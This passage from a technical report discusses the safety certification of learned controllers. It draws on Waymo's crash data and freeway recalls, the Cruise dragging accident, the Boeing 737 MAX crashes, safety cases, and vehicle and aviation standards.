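### What has to stay fixed

| Method | What may change | What has to stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | Anything | The observation of every error, and a tolerance for some errors |
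| Sequential test | Anything that affects the measured quantity | The promised rate or calibration data used for comparison |
| Sets computed for many parameter values | The listed parameters | The form of the dynamics and the list itself |
| Filter with an adjustable constraint | The forbidden condition | The world model and what the camera can show |
| Model updated during operation | The model's parameters, in small steps | The model's structure and the safety constraints |
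| Certificate repair | The controller and its barrier function | The dynamics and the set of unsafe states |
| Expansion of a safe region | The range of permitted controls | The dynamics during learning |
| Control that shapes human behaviour | How cautious people are | The rewards, the risks and the way people learn |

Combining the methods does not remove the limitations in the right-hand column, because a change that one method allows can break an assumption of another. For example, repairing a controller invalidates the filter's old calibration. The new controller may also yield more often, so other drivers learn to push in, which changes the situations it meets. A developer can limit these effects by changing one thing at a time, for example by freezing the software while collecting new calibration data, but other drivers keep adapting during the freeze.

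## Field records, accidents and official approval

A learned controller's crashes and near misses in public service provide evidence that nobody could have had before its release. One of the most detailed records of this kind comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company.

### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles in five US metropolitan areas without a human driver. Waymo compares all their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance. The totals in the first two rows below are calculated from the percentages it publishes.

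| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,023 | 182 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury, two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

The comparison group is everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same counties on the same types of road, including drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo takes the human crash counts from police records and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury count because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74 percent. Waymo could not adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

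The percentages depend on the human drivers as well as on the cars. Waymo's injury crash rate was 90 percent below the human rate in San Francisco but only 65 percent below it in Los Angeles, although Waymo's own rates were similar, at 0.67 and 0.86 per million miles. Most of the difference comes from the human rate, which was 2.7 times as high in San Francisco as in Los Angeles. A developer therefore can't assume that the 82 percent reduction will carry over to a new city.

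Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used public crash reports and methods from peer-reviewed papers, so others can repeat it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, also found a lower crash rate for Waymo in a study covering about 50 million miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*.

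### Why the record is weaker on deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. At the national average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, about three people would have died over the same distance with human drivers. Even if Waymo's cars had had no deaths, their mileage would fall just short of the 275 million death-free miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed to show statistically that a fleet's death rate is no higher than that average.

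The injury figure can't fill this gap because deaths make up such a small part of it. If the cars had already matched the death toll expected of average drivers, three more crashes with one death each would have doubled it. The number of injury crashes would have risen only from 182 to 185, still an 82 percent reduction. The count of serious crashes is more sensitive, since it would have doubled from three to six. But with only three serious crashes on record, the estimated reduction is uncertain, with a standard 95 percent interval of about 85 to 99 percent.

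Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 percent of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about fatal crashes that human drivers cause, but it can't reveal a kind of crash that only a machine would cause, because the sample contains none.

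The crash record also combines many software versions. Waymo says it decides whether a new version is safe enough before release, using tests and a formal safety argument rather than the crash record. It uses the record afterwards to check that process.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's analysis leaves out freeways, where its cars had driven too few miles for a comparison. In 2026 those cars repeatedly drove into freeway lanes closed for construction.

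One Waymo car in Phoenix passed the signs for a closed ramp on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the fleet's information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave more weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo stopped freeway trips again, changed the software and began to resume them on 25 June.

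The problem came back in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 6 November, a Waymo car also tried to overtake highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

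Waymo says none of the closed-lane incidents in the autumn caused a collision or an injury. The incidents would therefore not have changed its injury statistics, even if the statistics had included freeways. The DMV treated the incidents as evidence of danger because workers and equipment were in the closed lanes.

Twelve of the 13 incidents in April and May happened on two days, probably because cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at similar closures. The incidents therefore count as far fewer than 13 independent failures, and a month with few incidents may only mean that few closures lay on the cars' routes. To judge how much the June update helped, an assessor would need to know how many closures the cars handled correctly before and after it. The later incidents do show that the update did not fix the whole problem and that Waymo's checks had not revealed this.

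Other recalls concern similarly rare driving situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers cars that stopped for a school bus but started moving again too early, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers flooded lanes.

| Recall | Problem | Response when Waymo filed or soon after |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Car sets off before a school bus has switched off its lights or retracted its stop arm | New software |
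| May 2026 | Car slows but may not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road | Tighter weather limits and new maps |
| June 2026 | Car enters a freeway construction zone | New software and better information about closures |
| November 2026 | Car enters a closed freeway lane | No driverless freeway trips |
| November 2026 | Car does not stay stopped for police hand signals | New software |

Waymo responded to floods and closed lanes by narrowing the conditions in which its cars operate. This can work before the controller is repaired, but only if the company knows which conditions to avoid and can recognise them in time. Weather forecasts help with floods. The software failed to recognise lane closures, so avoiding freeways is more reliable than depending on it to detect every closure.

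### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, but it hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the accident for the two companies, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's data. According to their report of January 2024, the car moved a second time because its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and was programmed to leave the traffic lane after such an impact. One of the car's cameras showed the woman's legs throughout. The software detected them briefly but did not identify or track them as part of a person.

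The woman was therefore visible to the sensors but hidden from the software that chose the manoeuvre. As with the child whose feet are visible under the bus, better processing of the same images might have revealed her.

Pulling over is often a sensible backup policy because a car stopped in the road can cause another crash. But it is safe only if nobody is under the car, and the error that made the car pull over also kept it from recognising that the woman was there. A simpler rule, to stay still after hitting anything until someone has checked, would have avoided the dragging even if the car had not identified the woman. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

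In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that the cars would remain stationary after this kind of collision. Cruise estimated in its recall filing that, without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a human driver. At the estimated rates, the chance of such a collision in that distance was 5 to 39 percent, so that much driving would probably not have revealed the fault.

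Quinn Emanuel also criticised Cruise's dealings with regulators. Cruise employees tried to show officials a video of the whole accident, but a poor internet connection interfered, and the employees did not mention the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the accident, and a later California State Assembly document lists its deployment permit and driverless testing permit as lost. Regulators get most field data from developers, so approvals based on that data depend on complete reporting.

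### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has much stricter approval procedures, but two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX exposed a similar weakness. The aircraft's MCAS software, which had no learned parts, pushed the nose down when the wing seemed to meet the air at too steep an angle. It used only one of the aircraft's two sensors for this angle.

On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high, according to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's accident investigators. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots countered it more than 20 times before losing control. All 189 people on board died. In March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

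In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the unwanted movement within seconds, which in effect made them the backup policy. The assessment did not include tests of how pilots would respond when the same bad sensor also set off several other warnings.

After the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) estimated that the fault could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected it. The FAA still let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The revised MCAS compares both sensors, switches itself off if they disagree too much, acts only once per event, and leaves the pilots enough control to override it. The last two changes limit the harm even when the measured angle is wrong.

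### Safety cases

Developers often organise their evidence into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety cases for autonomous systems with learned components, with funding from the UK's defence laboratory. A case contains claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. "The car is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the developer divides it into narrower claims until evidence can support or refute each one. The developer also states, in a side claim, why the narrower claims together justify the broader one.

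Assessors then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, while an undercutting defeater only weakens the support for it. If a developer claims that a car keeps out of closed freeway lanes, a recorded entry into a closed lane would be a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater would be that every closure in the tests had the same arrangement of cones, which an assessor can find out before any car enters a closed lane.

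This allows the argument to include a hidden variable, provided someone thinks of it. Bloomfield and colleagues held workshops where outside experts suggested defeaters for their templates. They found no settled way to calculate how much the remaining doubts should reduce confidence in a system, and call this a research topic. In many cases, assessors can only judge whether the developer has answered each doubt well enough.

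### Standards and rules for road vehicles

The basic safety standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a braking computer that stops working. Salako and Muhammad explain that engineers rate each hazard by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it, and how easily someone can control it. The rating determines how rigorous the development and testing must be. But a car can drive into a closed lane even when every component works as designed.

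ISO 21448 covers this second kind of hazard, where the intended function is not good enough for the situation. Under this standard, developers test known dangerous situations, search for unknown ones, and continue both after release. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the two standards to learned components and adds requirements for the data used to train and test them.

UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product must address, but does not prescribe a single test or a maximum crash rate. The developer must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, including the risk from hazards that nobody has identified. The developer must also define measurements that would reveal, in operation, that a claim is no longer true. For closed lanes, a suitable measurement would be how often the vehicle enters one per thousand closures it encounters, whether or not anyone is hurt.

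Meeting these standards does not by itself authorize a car to drive on public roads. It is up to governments to apply the global UN rules of June 2026. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, while states such as California issue permits for driverless operation. California's DMV could therefore stop Waymo's freeway trips without a court case or a crash.

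California's 2026 regulations set stricter readiness criteria for permits and require wider data reporting, according to Sierra Daily News. They also let local emergency officials temporarily ban driverless cars from an area, and cars already inside must leave. Notice of a ban can alert a car to a danger beyond the range of its sensors, but only after an official knows about the danger.

Before the DMV lets Waymo back on freeways, it wants the company to prove that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Potter mentions no numerical threshold. If the DMV wanted 95 percent confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures it encounters, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without an entry. Waymo could get many of these from test drivers or a simulator, but repeated passes by the same closure would not be independent.

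### Rules for aircraft

Conventional aviation software must be traceable, meaning developers can link each part of the code to a requirement. They cannot do this for the individual weights of a trained network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed an approach called learning assurance, which it set out most fully in a March 2024 concept paper.

Under this approach, the developer specifies the conditions in which the network will operate and shows that the training and test data cover them. The developer must also show that the network performs well on new data and does not react sharply to small changes in its input. EASA expects further safeguards where these methods leave too much risk. It also expects systems to record data so that operators can check performance in service. The 2024 paper covers systems that assist people or work with them under human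 oversight. It does not cover fully autonomous systems or controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Many of the controllers in the research on safety certificates are trained this way. In November 2025, EASA began consulting on formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

In its 2024 roadmap, the FAA separates systems whose learning ends before use from those that continue to learn in operation. It proposes starting with lower-risk uses and gaining experience before moving to more critical ones. Since 2019, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, has been working on a development process for learned systems, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. The drafts cover models that developers train and freeze before approval, so they would not cover a controller that retrains itself in flight to repair its certificate.

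Another standard, ASTM F3269, describes how to contain a complex function with a monitor and a backup, as in the Simplex architecture. Developers then mainly have to prove that the monitor and backup are safe, and Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre shows how a backup can fail.

### Where a learned certificate fits

None of these standards or rules accepts a learned safety certificate alone as proof that a system is safe. They differ more in how they treat the evidence that accompanies it.

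| Document | Main evidence | Unknown hazards | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Analysis and tests of dangerous situations | Search for situations not yet known | Monitoring for new situations |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Argument about the learned component and its data | Gaps between the data and conditions of use | Monitoring and reassessment |
| UL 4600 | Complete safety case | Explicit argument about what may be missing | Measurements linked to the claims |
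| UN rules of 2026 | Safety audit and tests | Safety management by the manufacturer | Monitoring and reporting |
| EASA concept paper | Learning assurance and human oversight | Defined operating conditions and extra safeguards | Data recording and review |

A developer could still use a certificate within a safety case. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include a type of argument for claims that can be calculated or proved. For a learned barrier function, the claim might be that an aircraft has at least a 99.9 percent probability of staying within a permitted range of angles over one flight.

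The assessor would then need several side claims. The inequality must hold throughout the permitted range, not only at the points used for training. The model must describe the real aircraft, and the software on board must be the version the developer analysed. The sensors must also stay within the error limit the theorem assumes. If that limit were 2 degrees, the theorem would not apply to a flight like Lion Air 610, where the error was 21 degrees.
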